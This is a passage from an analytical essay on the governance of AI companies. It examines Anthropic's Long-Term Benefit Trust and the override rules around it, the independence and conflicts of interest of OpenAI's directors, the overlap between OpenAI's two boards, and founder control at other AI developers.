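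Anthropic did not give the percentages in that announcement. In an automated check of the rules, the reference site Longterm Wiki put one threshold at 75% of the voting power, excluding Class T and non-voting preferred stock. A second route required majorities of the founders' and investors' stock. Another of the site's checks put the first threshold at 85% from a year after the Trust's final phase-in, but was inconsistent about whether that date fell in 2024 or 2025. These machine-made summaries are weak evidence for exact figures, but they fit the company's account of a rising threshold and suggest that the founders and investors had a way to overrule the Trust without persuading nearly everybody else.

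By September 2026 Anthropic had amended its certificate again, and loops found nothing in the new version that allowed other stockholders to override the Trust. The certificate let the company convert Class T into ordinary common stock, but only with the consent of the Trust and supermajorities of several other classes. loops inferred that any remaining way to dismantle the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which was then unpublished. The certificate also mentioned a voting agreement that the Trust had apparently joined. Such an agreement can commit a stockholder to vote a certain way, so it might limit whom the trustees can elect.

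The listing changed this arrangement again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Class E would be the obvious way to do this. Before the filing became public, stol.it's *Anthropic plant vor Börsengang Gründerstimmenmehrheit*, a German-language news report, said that Anthropic planned to give employees a special class of stock as a casting vote on certain questions. A vote on changing the Trust would fit both that description and the filing's phrase "certain limited matters".

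If that reading is right, different stockholders now control the override. In 2023, a supermajority of stockholders could use it, and large investors could have supplied many of the votes. Now the founders would need their employees' support to use it. Public investors could not start the process themselves, because a block of 50.1% can outvote everyone else in the general stockholder vote. Strategic partners holding Class N have no vote. This answers the concern Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* raised in 2024 that Anthropic's structure might not withstand pressure from the big technology companies funding it.

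Investors were only part of the coalition that defeated OpenAI's board. The 745 employees who threatened to leave in support of a founder contributed at least as much as investors did. They had to risk their jobs to get their way, whereas the same alliance of founders and staff at Anthropic might be able to win simply by voting. There is a respectable argument for giving them that power, since founders and employees know the company well, many of them joined because of its mission, and somebody ought to be able to correct a Trust that has gone badly wrong. But they also own a great deal of stock, and the Trust's directors are supposed to judge their decisions.

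How much this matters depends on the terms. An override that needed six founders and 85% of employees would be a safeguard against a Trust that had lost almost everyone's confidence, but if it needed only four founders and a bare majority of the employees who voted, the Trust would stay in office only as long as management tolerated it.

### The dispute over the Trust's strength

The Trust's designers, writing in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, were responding to a gap in the law on PBCs. Directors who put the mission first may lose their seats if stockholders elect the whole board. The designers meant to remove that threat by letting disinterested trustees choose a majority of the directors, while leaving the directors with the duties of a conventional board. They also gave the company, and groups of long-standing stockholders with large enough holdings, the right to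 enforce the trust agreement in court.

Anthropic's founders hoped for stability as well as independence. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that the founders did not want their company to fall apart. At Thanksgiving 2023, days after Altman's removal, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, was assuring clients and investors that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, according to Time. Asked whether it could, Hadfield said, "Yes, I think we could."

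*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. It observed that the public knew about the Trust from only three accounts, two by Anthropic or the Trust's designers and one in a magazine, and that none gave the terms on which stockholders could overrule, modify or abolish it. The post did not establish that the Trust was powerless, but a company that wants credit for limiting its own power can reasonably be expected to publish the terms of those limits.

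The charge is now somewhat weaker. The Trust has elected several directors, and its right to a majority is now a term of the company's public stock. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* also reports that the prospectus warns investors that the Trust's interests may differ from theirs, which the company would have little reason to do if the Trust were powerless. But the Trust is known to have used its power only to make appointments that the company welcomed. Outsiders have not seen it elect a director over the founders' objections or remove one who sided with them, which are the cases in which the override would matter.

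Critics also object to the trustees' choice of directors. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Anthropic's governance weak, opaque and open to investors' influence, and objects that at least one director elected by the Trust has no visible focus on catastrophic risk from AI. Mowshowitz likewise sees the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A defender can correctly reply that taking management's advice about candidates does not give management legal control, because the trustees can stop taking it whenever they like and still have the power to choose. But trustees who have always appointed people the founders find congenial may have no candidates of their own ready when they stop agreeing with the founders.

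The Trust's power seems substantial but limited. It can appoint a majority of the board, and those directors can dismiss the chief executive, which is more than most outside bodies can do to a company of this size. But it probably cannot win a long fight against united founders and staff. Its position is strongest when the founders disagree or the employees are divided, because an override would then be hard to organize.

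### Staggered terms, term limits, cause and outside nominators

Reformers who want to protect directors from pressure often borrow measures from ordinary companies. Each measure makes some directors harder to remove, so its effect depends on who is on the board at the time.

On a staggered board, only some of the directors come up for election each year. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic will adopt a staggered board once the Class F share is gone, with three groups of similar size serving three-year terms. With seven seats, replacing a majority through ordinary elections would take at least two annual meetings. This would give the board time to resist anyone who suddenly gained a majority of the stockholders' votes or control of the Trust's Class T share. Under the filing, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose even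 if that share passed to a holder with no commitment to the mission.

Staggering delays outsiders. *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (2002), by Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian, examined hostile takeover bids from 1996 to 2000 and found that an effective staggered board raised the average target's chance of staying independent from 34% to 61%. The benefit to companies is less clear. *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (2017), by Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe, found no evidence that staggering lowered companies' value, and found a positive relation at those that depended more on innovation or on stakeholders' commitment. Neither study measured loyalty to a mission. Staggering would not have protected OpenAI's directors in 2023, because they resigned.

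A staggered board could even work against the body meant to protect the mission. If the directors came to share management's view, a trust or foundation would have to wait years to replace them, unless it kept the right to remove them early. Under Delaware's default rule, directors on a staggered board can be removed only for cause unless the charter provides otherwise, so a company that adopts staggered terms can weaken its controlling body by accident.

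"Cause" generally means serious misconduct or neglect, not a policy disagreement or a loss of confidence. Requiring cause would have helped Toner in the autumn of 2023, when Altman was discussing with other directors whether she should go. It would also have helped Altman keep his board seat, since the directors would have had to prove that his lack of candour was serious enough to count as cause. Under a better, narrower rule, outside directors could be removed only for cause or by a large majority, while executives would lose their board seats when they lost their jobs.

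A body that can choose directors may not fully control their removal. Where one class of stock elects particular directors, Delaware's statute reserves removal without cause to that class, but it does not expressly do the same for removal with cause. Unless Anthropic's charter settles the point, the founders, with a majority of the general vote, might claim the power to remove a Trust-elected director for misconduct. OpenAI Group's other investors could try a similar argument against the Foundation's appointees. The Trust or the Foundation would still choose the replacement, but a dispute over what counted as cause could distract a critical director when the board most needed their attention.

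Directors who work with the same chief executive for ten years tend to become friends or admirers, and term limits protect against this. But term limits also create vacancies on known dates, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both struggled to fill vacancies. A chief executive who dislikes a director can wait for the term to end. Whether a term is renewable matters more than its length. A director with a single six-year term has no reappointment to worry about, whereas a trustee with a renewable one-year term has to think about it every year. A long single term is riskier if the director is a poor choice, so it needs a workable way to remove someone who stops attending or takes a conflicting job.

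An outside nominator counters the tendency of self-perpetuating bodies to choose people like themselves. The United States uses one for the Comptroller General, who heads the government's audit office. A commission of congressional leaders recommends candidates, the president nominates one, and the Senate must confirm the nominee for a single 15-year term. A university, a scientific academy or a panel of retired judges could similarly draw up a list of candidates for the OpenAI Foundation or the Trust, and the sitting members would have to choose from it.

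KSL reported that Anthropic is using a Nasdaq exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its board's nominating committee. The exemption frees companies controlled by a single holder from having independent directors in charge of nominations. The Trust keeps the final say over its four seats, but whoever prepares the shortlist has considerable influence over the result, especially when the trustees choosing from it work part-time and have few staff.

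Outside nominators have their own loyalties. A scientific academy may favour distinguished researchers who have never had to dismiss anyone, and an elected attorney general may favour political allies. Having the nominator draw up a list and the sitting members choose from it limits the damage either could do alone. But both must then act before a seat can be filled, so the rules would need a deadline and a default choice in case either missed it.

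## Independence and conflicts of interest

Even a careful appointment process can select a director who sells software to the company or hopes to work there. An independent director generally has no job at the company and no tie likely to sway his or her judgment, but stock exchanges, tax authorities, courts and AI developers disagree about which ties count. Their definitions draw on four ideas: having no job at the company, owning no part of it, doing no business with it, and not depending on its chief executive for friendship or a career.

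### How the tests differ

Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, does not count a director as independent if he or she has worked for the company in the past three years. The same applies to anyone who received more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve months of that period, leaving aside board fees and a few other exceptions. Directors are also disqualified if they run, control or are a partner in a business whose payments to or from the company exceed $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is more. The board must then decide that no other relationship would interfere with the director's judgment. Owning the company's stock does not disqualify a director.

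The 5% limit is generous to customers of a large company. If a developer takes in $20 billion a year, a customer can pay it $1 billion and the customer's chief executive can still count as an independent director.

Charity law deals more with directors who profit from the organisation. A scholar of nonprofit accountability, writing in The Conversation, notes that directors of a tax-exempt charity cannot take a share of its earnings. Charities report on their federal tax return how many voting directors are independent. A director does not count as independent if the charity or a related organisation pays them as an employee, if they earn more than $10,000 from either as a contractor, or if they have a reportable business dealing with either, directly or through a relative or affiliated organisation. California also limits paid staff, contractors and their close relatives to 49% of the board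 seats at charities incorporated there, though OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation.

Anthropic's trustees, but not the directors they elect, face a stricter rule on ownership. In 2023 Anthropic called the trustees "financially disinterested" and said the Trust's arrangements would insulate them from any financial interest in the company. It did not say in that announcement whether a trustee's employer could be a customer.

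OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. An independent director cannot be an employee or manager, and cannot have a relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. Whether a director meets the second condition is left to "the determination of the PBC Board", so the Group's directors decide whether they are themselves independent.

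| Test | Job at the company | Ownership | Business dealings | Social and career ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq | Disqualifies, and for three years afterwards | Allowed | Disqualify above a threshold | Some family ties disqualify; the board judges the rest |
| Federal tax return for charities | Disqualifies, if paid | No general bar | Disqualify if reportable | Relatives' dealings count; friendship does not |
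| OpenAI Group's memorandum | Disqualifies | The Group's board judges | The Group's board judges | The Group's board judges |
| Anthropic's trustees | A salary would be a financial interest | Disqualifies | Not specified in 2023 | Not specified in 2023 |

Altman would nearly pass the test based on ownership but would plainly fail the others. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he has repeatedly said he has no direct stake in OpenAI, and that he confirmed in court that he has an indirect one through the start-up investor Y Combinator. He would not count as independent under Nasdaq's rules because he runs the company. An outside director paid in shares would pass Nasdaq's test but fail the one for Anthropic's trustees.

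The courts have examined friendship more closely than the exchanges have. In the *Oracle* case (2003), the company had asked two Stanford professors to investigate other directors, who included a Stanford colleague and important donors to the university. Delaware's Court of Chancery doubted the professors' independence because of these ties. But in *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), the state's Supreme Court held that moving in the same social circles as a chief executive was not enough to disqualify a director. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), it gave more weight to a director's long career that was owed to the chief executive's family. Since 2025, Delaware's statute has presumed that a director of a listed company is disinterested in a transaction if the director is not a party to it and the board has found the director independent under the exchange's rules. A stockholder needs substantial and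 specific facts to rebut this presumption. The change gives more legal weight to Nasdaq's test, which leaves friendship to the board's discretion.

Career ties can also include the prospect of a future job. When Cuéllar left Anthropic's Trust in August 2026 to work for the company, he gave up his power over its board. Nobody has shown that this prospect affected his work as a trustee. A cooling-off period of a year or two between such roles would remove the concern, though it might also deter some good candidates.

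### The outside interests of OpenAI's directors

In 2023 OpenAI described its board as majority independent and said that independent directors held no equity in the company. After Hurd left that summer, half the directors were employees, so the board had an independent majority only if one of those employees, presumably Altman, counted as independent.

Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI, but had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. OpenAI replied that this arrangement was temporary and meant to set the fund up quickly, and that Altman had invested none of his own money and took no share of the profits. OpenAI transferred control of the fund to someone else in 2024.

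Other outside directors besides Hoffman, who left the board over Inflection AI, also had interests in the industry. D'Angelo ran Quora, whose Poe service offers chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors. In late October 2023, Poe began paying people who built chatbots on it, and less than two weeks later OpenAI announced its own store for custom chatbots. Commentators noticed the overlap after Altman's removal, but no public evidence shows that it influenced D'Angelo's vote. Zilis had children with Musk, who founded xAI in the month she left the board. Nasdaq's rule on relatives concerns the company's own executives, so its fixed limits would not have covered her relationship with Musk.

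Critics of Toner and McCauley pointed to a different kind of tie, their links with effective altruism. Donors in that movement had funded much of the research on AI safety, including work at Toner's centre. None of the four tests covers shared beliefs, and a board that exists to protect a mission may appoint directors because of their beliefs about AI.

OpenAI's current directors have more commercial ties than those who removed Altman. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026), the coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, listed six of the Foundation's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

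- Taylor, the chair, runs Sierra, which builds customer-service chatbots using OpenAI's models.
- D'Angelo still runs Quora, and Poe is a major OpenAI customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
- Vélez and Vince run banks that buy OpenAI's products.
- Altman has invested in several of OpenAI's partners and suppliers.

All six also sit on the Group's nine-member board. Eight of the nine are independent if only employment counts, but counting every tie on the list leaves three: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer. The journalist's newsletter Obsolete made a similar count when the restructuring went through in October 2025 and found that four of the Group's eight directors at the time plausibly failed the memorandum's test.

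The coalition's list includes both strong and weak ties. A bank that buys software from OpenAI can buy it elsewhere, and its payments are unlikely to approach 5% of OpenAI's revenue. Sierra depends more on OpenAI because it builds its product on OpenAI's models, and a decision to withhold one could affect it directly. Ogunlesi's firm benefits if AI developers need more computing power, whichever of them succeeds. These ties are reasons for the Group to publish how it judged each director, as the coalition has asked, but they don't show that any director has put a private interest first.

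Altman's investments have attracted the most scrutiny. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site critical of OpenAI, puts his stake in the fusion company Helion at about $1.7 billion, while OpenAI has been negotiating to buy power from Helion. The site also alleges self-dealing over OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo hold shares. Under Nasdaq's rules, D'Angelo's holding would not automatically disqualify him as an independent director unless it gave him control of Cerebras.

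Altman denies that his investments influenced OpenAI's decisions. According to Outlook Business, he testified that he stays out of discussions where he may have a conflict, and called this routine practice. Taylor testified that Altman had been "forthright" about his outside interests, and Altman recused himself from recent talks about Helion, as Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman's Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI's IPO* reported.

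### OpenAI's conflict policy and the limits of recusal

In March 2024, OpenAI announced the result of the WilmerHale review and said it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, but it did not publish the text. Two months earlier, Wired's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public* (2024) had reported that the company refused to provide the existing policy, although its tax filings had long promised copies to anyone who asked. Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that the details were still secret.

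Under OpenAI's policy, an audit committee reviews possible conflicts of interest involving directors and officers, including Altman. In May 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing on the audit committee and for its records. OpenAI had never disclosed the audit committee's findings, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* (2026).

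The California memorandum requires the Group to have conflict policies and to staff its audit, pay and nominating committees entirely with independent directors. Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that these committees existed. But Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*, citing the Wall Street Journal, had reported in July that Vince would chair the audit committee. If OpenAI is following the memorandum, the Group's board must have judged him independent even though his bank is a customer.

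Under a typical policy, a director discloses an interest, the other directors decide whether it is a conflict, and if so, the conflicted director leaves before they discuss the matter and vote. This is harder on a small board. On the three-member board that followed Altman's return, Taylor and D'Angelo both ran companies that sold chatbots. If both had recused themselves from a decision about selling models to such companies, Summers would have decided alone or, more likely, the board would have lacked a quorum.

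Recusal works best for a deal with a named company. When the Group negotiates with Helion, Altman can recuse himself, leaving eight directors. When it negotiates with Cerebras, he and D'Angelo can both do so, leaving seven. But a decision to withhold a powerful model for six months would affect OpenAI's customers, suppliers and partners. If all six directors on the coalition's list stepped aside, three would be left, fewer than the default quorum of five. If the six stayed to make up the quorum but did not vote, the motion would still need five votes and could get only three.

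The board could delegate the decision to a committee of directors without conflicts. Since 2025, when most directors have a conflict over a transaction, Delaware's statute has protected the decision from legal challenge only if a committee with at least two disinterested members approves it. However, OpenAI would probably not treat such general interests as conflicts, and all nine directors would vote. For its most important decisions, then, who sits on the board matters more than the recusal policy. Recusal also does little to limit a chief executive's influence outside the boardroom. The employees negotiating with Helion ultimately report to Altman even when he recuses himself.

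Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board on 9 September 2026 while serving as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced AI models. He had previously led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The OpenAI Foundation said that in his government role he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Federal criminal law already bars government employees from working on matters that affect the finances of an organisation they serve as a director. The recusal from all model evaluations is broader, and presumably also keeps him away from competitors' confidential test results.

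This arrangement lets Christiano take part in OpenAI's safety decisions, but the government loses one of its experts on evaluating models. The Foundation did not say in its announcement whether he still holds any equity from his time as an employee. He has shown some willingness to disagree with the company in public. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

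### The overlap between OpenAI's two boards

With Christiano, the Foundation has eleven directors. Nine of them make up the Group's entire board. The other two, Christiano and Zico Kolter, sit only on the Foundation's board and attend the Group's meetings as observers. Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

Both attorneys general required some separation between the boards of the Foundation and the Group. The SSC's chair may not sit on the Group's board. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation also had until 28 October 2026, one year after the restructuring, to have at least two directors, including that chair, who were not on the Group's board. Christiano's appointment met this requirement seven weeks before the deadline.

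California's slightly different wording calls for at least one "current" Foundation director, besides the SSC's chair, to serve only on that board within the year. If "current" means someone who was a director in October 2025, a newcomer does not count, and one of the directors on both boards should have left the Group's board. If it means anyone in office at the deadline, Christiano is enough. *OpenAI Report Card* takes the second view, although it criticizes OpenAI for doing the bare minimum.

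Christiano and Kolter, the only Foundation directors who do not also sit on the Group's board, cannot do much by themselves. Removing a Group director takes six votes if all eleven Foundation directors vote, so they would need four directors who sit on both boards to vote against a colleague or themselves. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped to organise the Not For Private Gain letters, told Obsolete that the overlap significantly undermines the Foundation's power to hire and fire the Group's directors. An article in The Conversation likewise found it hard to see how the directors could oversee themselves. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not answer when asked what safeguards would protect the Foundation's independence.

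Another former employee, Todor Markov, thought the problem was partly mitigated because the Foundation's directors owe a legal duty to the mission that the attorneys general can enforce. The argument is stronger on safety and security, where the Group's directors may consider only the mission, so a person on both boards has the same duty on each. The duties can differ on other matters, such as a share issue that dilutes the Foundation's stake, or the staff and technology that the Group must supply to the Foundation for free. The memorandum requires directors on both boards to attend annual training on their two sets of duties, which the Group's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide. One practical advantage of overlap is that the Foundation's directors learn what the Group's directors know.

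### Whether independent directors improve results

Most studies find little connection between board independence and profits. *Meta-Analytic Reviews of Board Composition, Leadership Structure, and Financial Performance* (1998), by Dan Dalton and colleagues, pooled 159 samples covering about 40,000 observations and found no meaningful relationship between the share of outsiders on a board and the company's performance. *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (2002), by Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black, followed 934 large American companies. It found that unprofitable companies tended to add independent directors, but companies with more independent directors did not do better in later years.

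As with board size, legal requirements allow a cleaner test. In *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas studied American reforms of the early 2000s that forced some companies to add outside directors. This improved performance where information about the company was easy to obtain and worsened it where such information was hard to obtain. An AI developer looks more like the second kind of company, because its most important facts are technical and secret.

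Sudden deaths provide another test, since they remove directors for reasons unrelated to the business. Bang Dang Nguyen and Kasper Meisner Nielsen, in *The Value of Independent Directors* (2010), found that share prices fell by an average of 0.85% after an independent director died suddenly. Investors evidently valued these directors, but the fall measures only their value to stockholders.

The studies more relevant to a controlling board examine whether directors discipline a chief executive. Michael Weisbach's *Outside Directors and CEO Turnover* (1988) covered 367 companies and found that chief executives of poorly performing companies were more likely to lose their jobs where outsiders held at least 60% of the board seats. *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), by Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim, also considered social ties, such as a shared university or home region. Among America's 100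 largest companies, 87% of boards were independent by the conventional definition, but only 62% were also socially independent of the chief executive. The socially independent boards paid chief executives less and linked dismissal more closely to performance.

*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) found that directors who joined after the chief executive took office monitored less closely, even when they counted as independent. By that measure OpenAI's position looks weak, because only one of the eight outsiders on the Group's board, D'Angelo, was already a director when Altman became chief executive in 2019. But Toner also joined after Altman took over, and she voted to remove him. The finding is an average across ordinary companies, where chief executives often influence nominations, and it can't predict how a particular director will behave.

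### Whether directors without a stake will fight

Some governance scholars argue that directors with no money in a company have little reason to endure a long and unpleasant fight over it, since they gain nothing by winning and can end the trouble by resigning. Bhagat, Dennis Carey and Elson gave this argument some support in *Director Ownership, Corporate Performance, and Management Turnover* (1999), which found that poorly performing companies were more likely to replace the chief executive when outside directors held more valuable stakes. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Angie Low and René Stulz found in *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (2017) that companies did worse after an independent director left unexpectedly. Their evidence suggested that this was more because directors had left when they saw trouble coming than because their leaving caused it.

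Several Republican state attorneys general made a related complaint about Altman in a letter to the federal securities regulator, reported by the Hindustan Times. They argued that because he has no direct equity in OpenAI, his finances have "only limited alignment" with the company's performance. They were concerned that he had invested in other companies that might do business with OpenAI.

Equity gives a director a reason to protect the value of the shares. In November 2023, a pending sale of employees' stock valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, which gave the staff a strong financial reason to want Altman back. If the outside directors had also owned shares, the sale would have given them a reason to agree with the staff. Of the four directors who removed Altman, only Sutskever worked at the company, and he changed sides a day before the three outsiders settled.

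These directors do need some reason to persist, since conviction will not sustain everyone through weeks of hostile publicity and threats of litigation. A controlling board can pay its members a substantial cash fee, cover their legal costs and give them their own lawyers without tying any of this to the share price. Directors who needed reappointment to keep a large fee would become dependent on it, so such a fee works best with a single fixed term.

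## Chief executives and other officers on the board

Most American companies give the chief executive a seat on the board, and some add a president or another founder. Outside directors therefore usually serve alongside people whose work they have to judge.

### What an executive gains from a seat

A chief executive who is not a director still attends most board meetings to report and answer questions, but leaves when the directors ask. An executive who is a director has a right to attend, can inspect the company's records, and votes on whatever the board decides. That includes filling board vacancies, so executives with seats can help choose the people who will later set executives' pay and decide whether they keep their jobs. Losing the job does not automatically end the directorship, so a dismissed chief executive may stay on the board and vote on a successor.

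Directors speak less freely about a chief executive's performance when he is in the room. They can ask him to step out, but if the board never meets without him, he will take the request as a sign that something is wrong. Legal advice is also hard to keep from him. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), Delaware's Court of Chancery held that a company generally cannot withhold from a director the legal advice its board receives while he is serving. The exceptions include advice to a special committee that the board has openly formed, and cases in which the director already knows that he and the board are opponents. Directors who want to ask quietly whether they can dismiss a colleague may therefore need their own lawyers.

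The chair of the board also usually sets the agenda, decides which papers the directors see beforehand, and speaks for the board between meetings. An executive who chairs the board can keep an awkward subject off the agenda for months without refusing to discuss it. If that executive also works for the chief executive, the two supervise each other.

### OpenAI before and after the crisis

In 2023, Brockman chaired the OpenAI board that supervised Altman and also worked under him as president. Executives held half the seats, and no outside director had a chair's standing to raise concerns formally with Altman on the board's behalf.

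The four directors who removed Altman bypassed Brockman, the board's chair. Glass Lewis' *OpenAI and the Value of Governance* (2023), an analysis by a firm that advises institutional investors on how to vote, noted that the board was even smaller once Altman and Brockman "were recused from discussions". "Recused" is a generous term, because directors who recuse themselves know what they are missing, and these two did not know that the others were discussing Altman's removal.

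From late November 2023 until March 2024, no executive sat on the board. Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo oversaw the WilmerHale review, and Altman had no vote on how they handled it. OpenAI announced the review's conclusion and his return to the board on the same day, along with three new outside directors. The company's operation for more than three months under this arrangement is some evidence that its chief executive does not need a board seat to do his job, although Altman had also just shown that he could get his way without one.

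Altman has been the only executive on the board since then, and Taylor, an outsider, has remained its chair. Brockman returned to the company but not to the board. Fidji Simo, one of the three outside directors who joined in March 2024, gave up her seat after taking a senior job at OpenAI in 2025.

Altman's single seat still matters because of the decisions he makes as chief executive. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, explains that an internal group at OpenAI assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, but Altman or his designee decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Foundation's SSC can step in. If the Group's board takes up the matter, it has to judge a decision by its own chief executive, who has one of the nine votes.

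### Anthropic's president in the chair

The cover of Anthropic's registration statement lists Dario Amodei as chief executive and a director, and Daniela Amodei as president and chairperson of the board. The president therefore chairs the board that supervises the chief executive, as at OpenAI until November 2023, but Anthropic's president and chief executive are also sister and brother.

Anthropic also has two checks that OpenAI lacked: the Trust's right to elect four of the seven directors, and a lead independent director, an outsider who does part of the chair's work when the chair is an executive. KSL reported that Reed Hastings holds the post. Lead directors typically run the sessions that executives do not attend, review the agenda and can call the independent directors together. How much this limits an executive chair depends on the company's rules. A lead director has real power if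 they can put an item on the agenda over the chair's objection, rather than merely being consulted.

Hastings got his seat from the Trust rather than from the founders' votes. When he joined, Anthropic cited his service on the boards of Facebook, Microsoft and Bloomberg, and his more than 25 years as chief executive of Netflix. He knows how a board can challenge a founder, but he spent most of his career as a founder himself and might sympathise with the Amodeis.

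Anthropic also describes itself as a "controlled company", Nasdaq's term for a company in which one person, group or other company holds more than half of the votes for electing directors. The Trust's control over Anthropic's board meets this test. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors, and it can let executives take part in nominating directors and setting executive pay. It must still have an independent audit committee, and its independent directors must meet regularly on their own.

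The usual justification for the exemption is that a controlling owner can protect its own interests. A parent company with most of the votes has its own staff, has money at stake, and can vote out managers who disappoint it. Anthropic's Trust has the votes but only a handful of part-time trustees. Although the Trust was set up to be independent of management, its voting power exempts the company from a rule that keeps management out of nominations, and so allows Daniela Amodei to sit on the nominating committee.

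At most listed companies, the nominating committee proposes board candidates, recommends who sits on the other committees, and organises the board's annual review of its own work. If Anthropic's committee does the same, the company's president has a say in who sits on the board's safety and risk committee and in how the board assesses its supervision of her.

In its filing, Anthropic defended the founders' control by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", The Straits Times reported. This defense has some merit. According to Time, Dario Amodei wrote most of the OpenAI charter that committed that company to developing powerful AI safely, and Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. A president also knows what her board lacks, and may find better candidates than a trustee who visits occasionally.

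However, the committee could get all of this knowledge by asking her opinion, without giving her a vote. The founders' sincerity is also a poor reason to let them help choose their supervisors, because sincere people misjudge risks too, and the outside directors are there to notice when they do. Anthropic declined to comment for KSL's report, so it has not explained why the president needed to be a member. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic is taking a similar gamble on its founders, but trustees serve one-year terms, while Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company largely indefinitely.

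### Founder control as a rival answer

Other AI developers have avoided a repeat of November 2023 by making the founder almost impossible to remove. Musk set up xAI as a PBC in 2023, but it had dropped that status by 2024 and became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. Stuart Riddick of the asset manager Aberdeen writes in *Anthropic Börsengang zeigt, warum Governance gerade bei KI-Unternehmen besonders wichtig ist* that SpaceX's Class B shares carry ten votes each, that their holders elect a majority of the board, and that these rights never expire. The Straits Times reported that SpaceX's share sale had concentrated power in Musk's hands. Directors who dismissed him could expect to lose their seats soon afterwards.

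Mira Murati, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive during the crisis, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Press reports that year said that she had one more vote on its board than all the other directors combined. Delaware law allows a company's charter to give some directors more votes than others. Unless the company changes that rule, the other directors cannot outvote her on anything, including whether she keeps her job.

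Founder control has advantages. Investors and employees know before they join who will win a dispute, so they have less reason to start one. A founder who cannot lose the job can also refuse to release a profitable but dangerous model, though the same founder could insist on releasing it. The Straits Times reports that Meta, whose founder Mark Zuckerberg controls most of its votes, agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety. Activist shareholders had spent years trying to raise the issue at its annual meetings.

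Voting control also does not protect a founder from staff leaving or threatening to leave. Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026. Thinking Machines lost its chief technology officer, Barret Zoph, and two other senior researchers to OpenAI in January 2026. OpenAI's board backed down in 2023 largely because the staff threatened to leave.

Anthropic's design falls between these models, because any four of its seven founders could vote Dario Amodei out of his board seat at an election. Musk at SpaceX and Murati at Thinking Machines face no such check. Riddick argues that investors who give up conventional rights should at least know who interprets the company's mission and what happens if that interpretation is wrong. At both companies, one person interprets the mission, and what happens after a mistake depends on whether that person admits it.

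### Research on combining the two top jobs

Many American companies make one person both chair and chief executive, and researchers have spent decades looking for an effect on profits. The 1998 review by Dalton and colleagues that found no link between outside directors and performance also pooled 69 samples on this question, with about 13,000 observations, and found no meaningful relationship.

James Brickley, Jeffrey Coles and Gregg Jarrell suggested one reason in *Leadership Structure* (1997). When large companies had a separate chair, that person was often the previous chief executive or another insider, so there were few independent chairs to study. In *Apprentice, Departure, and Demotion* (2013), Ryan Krause and Matthew Semadeni found that separating the jobs tended to help companies that were doing badly and harm those doing well. These opposite effects could average out to nearly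 zero.

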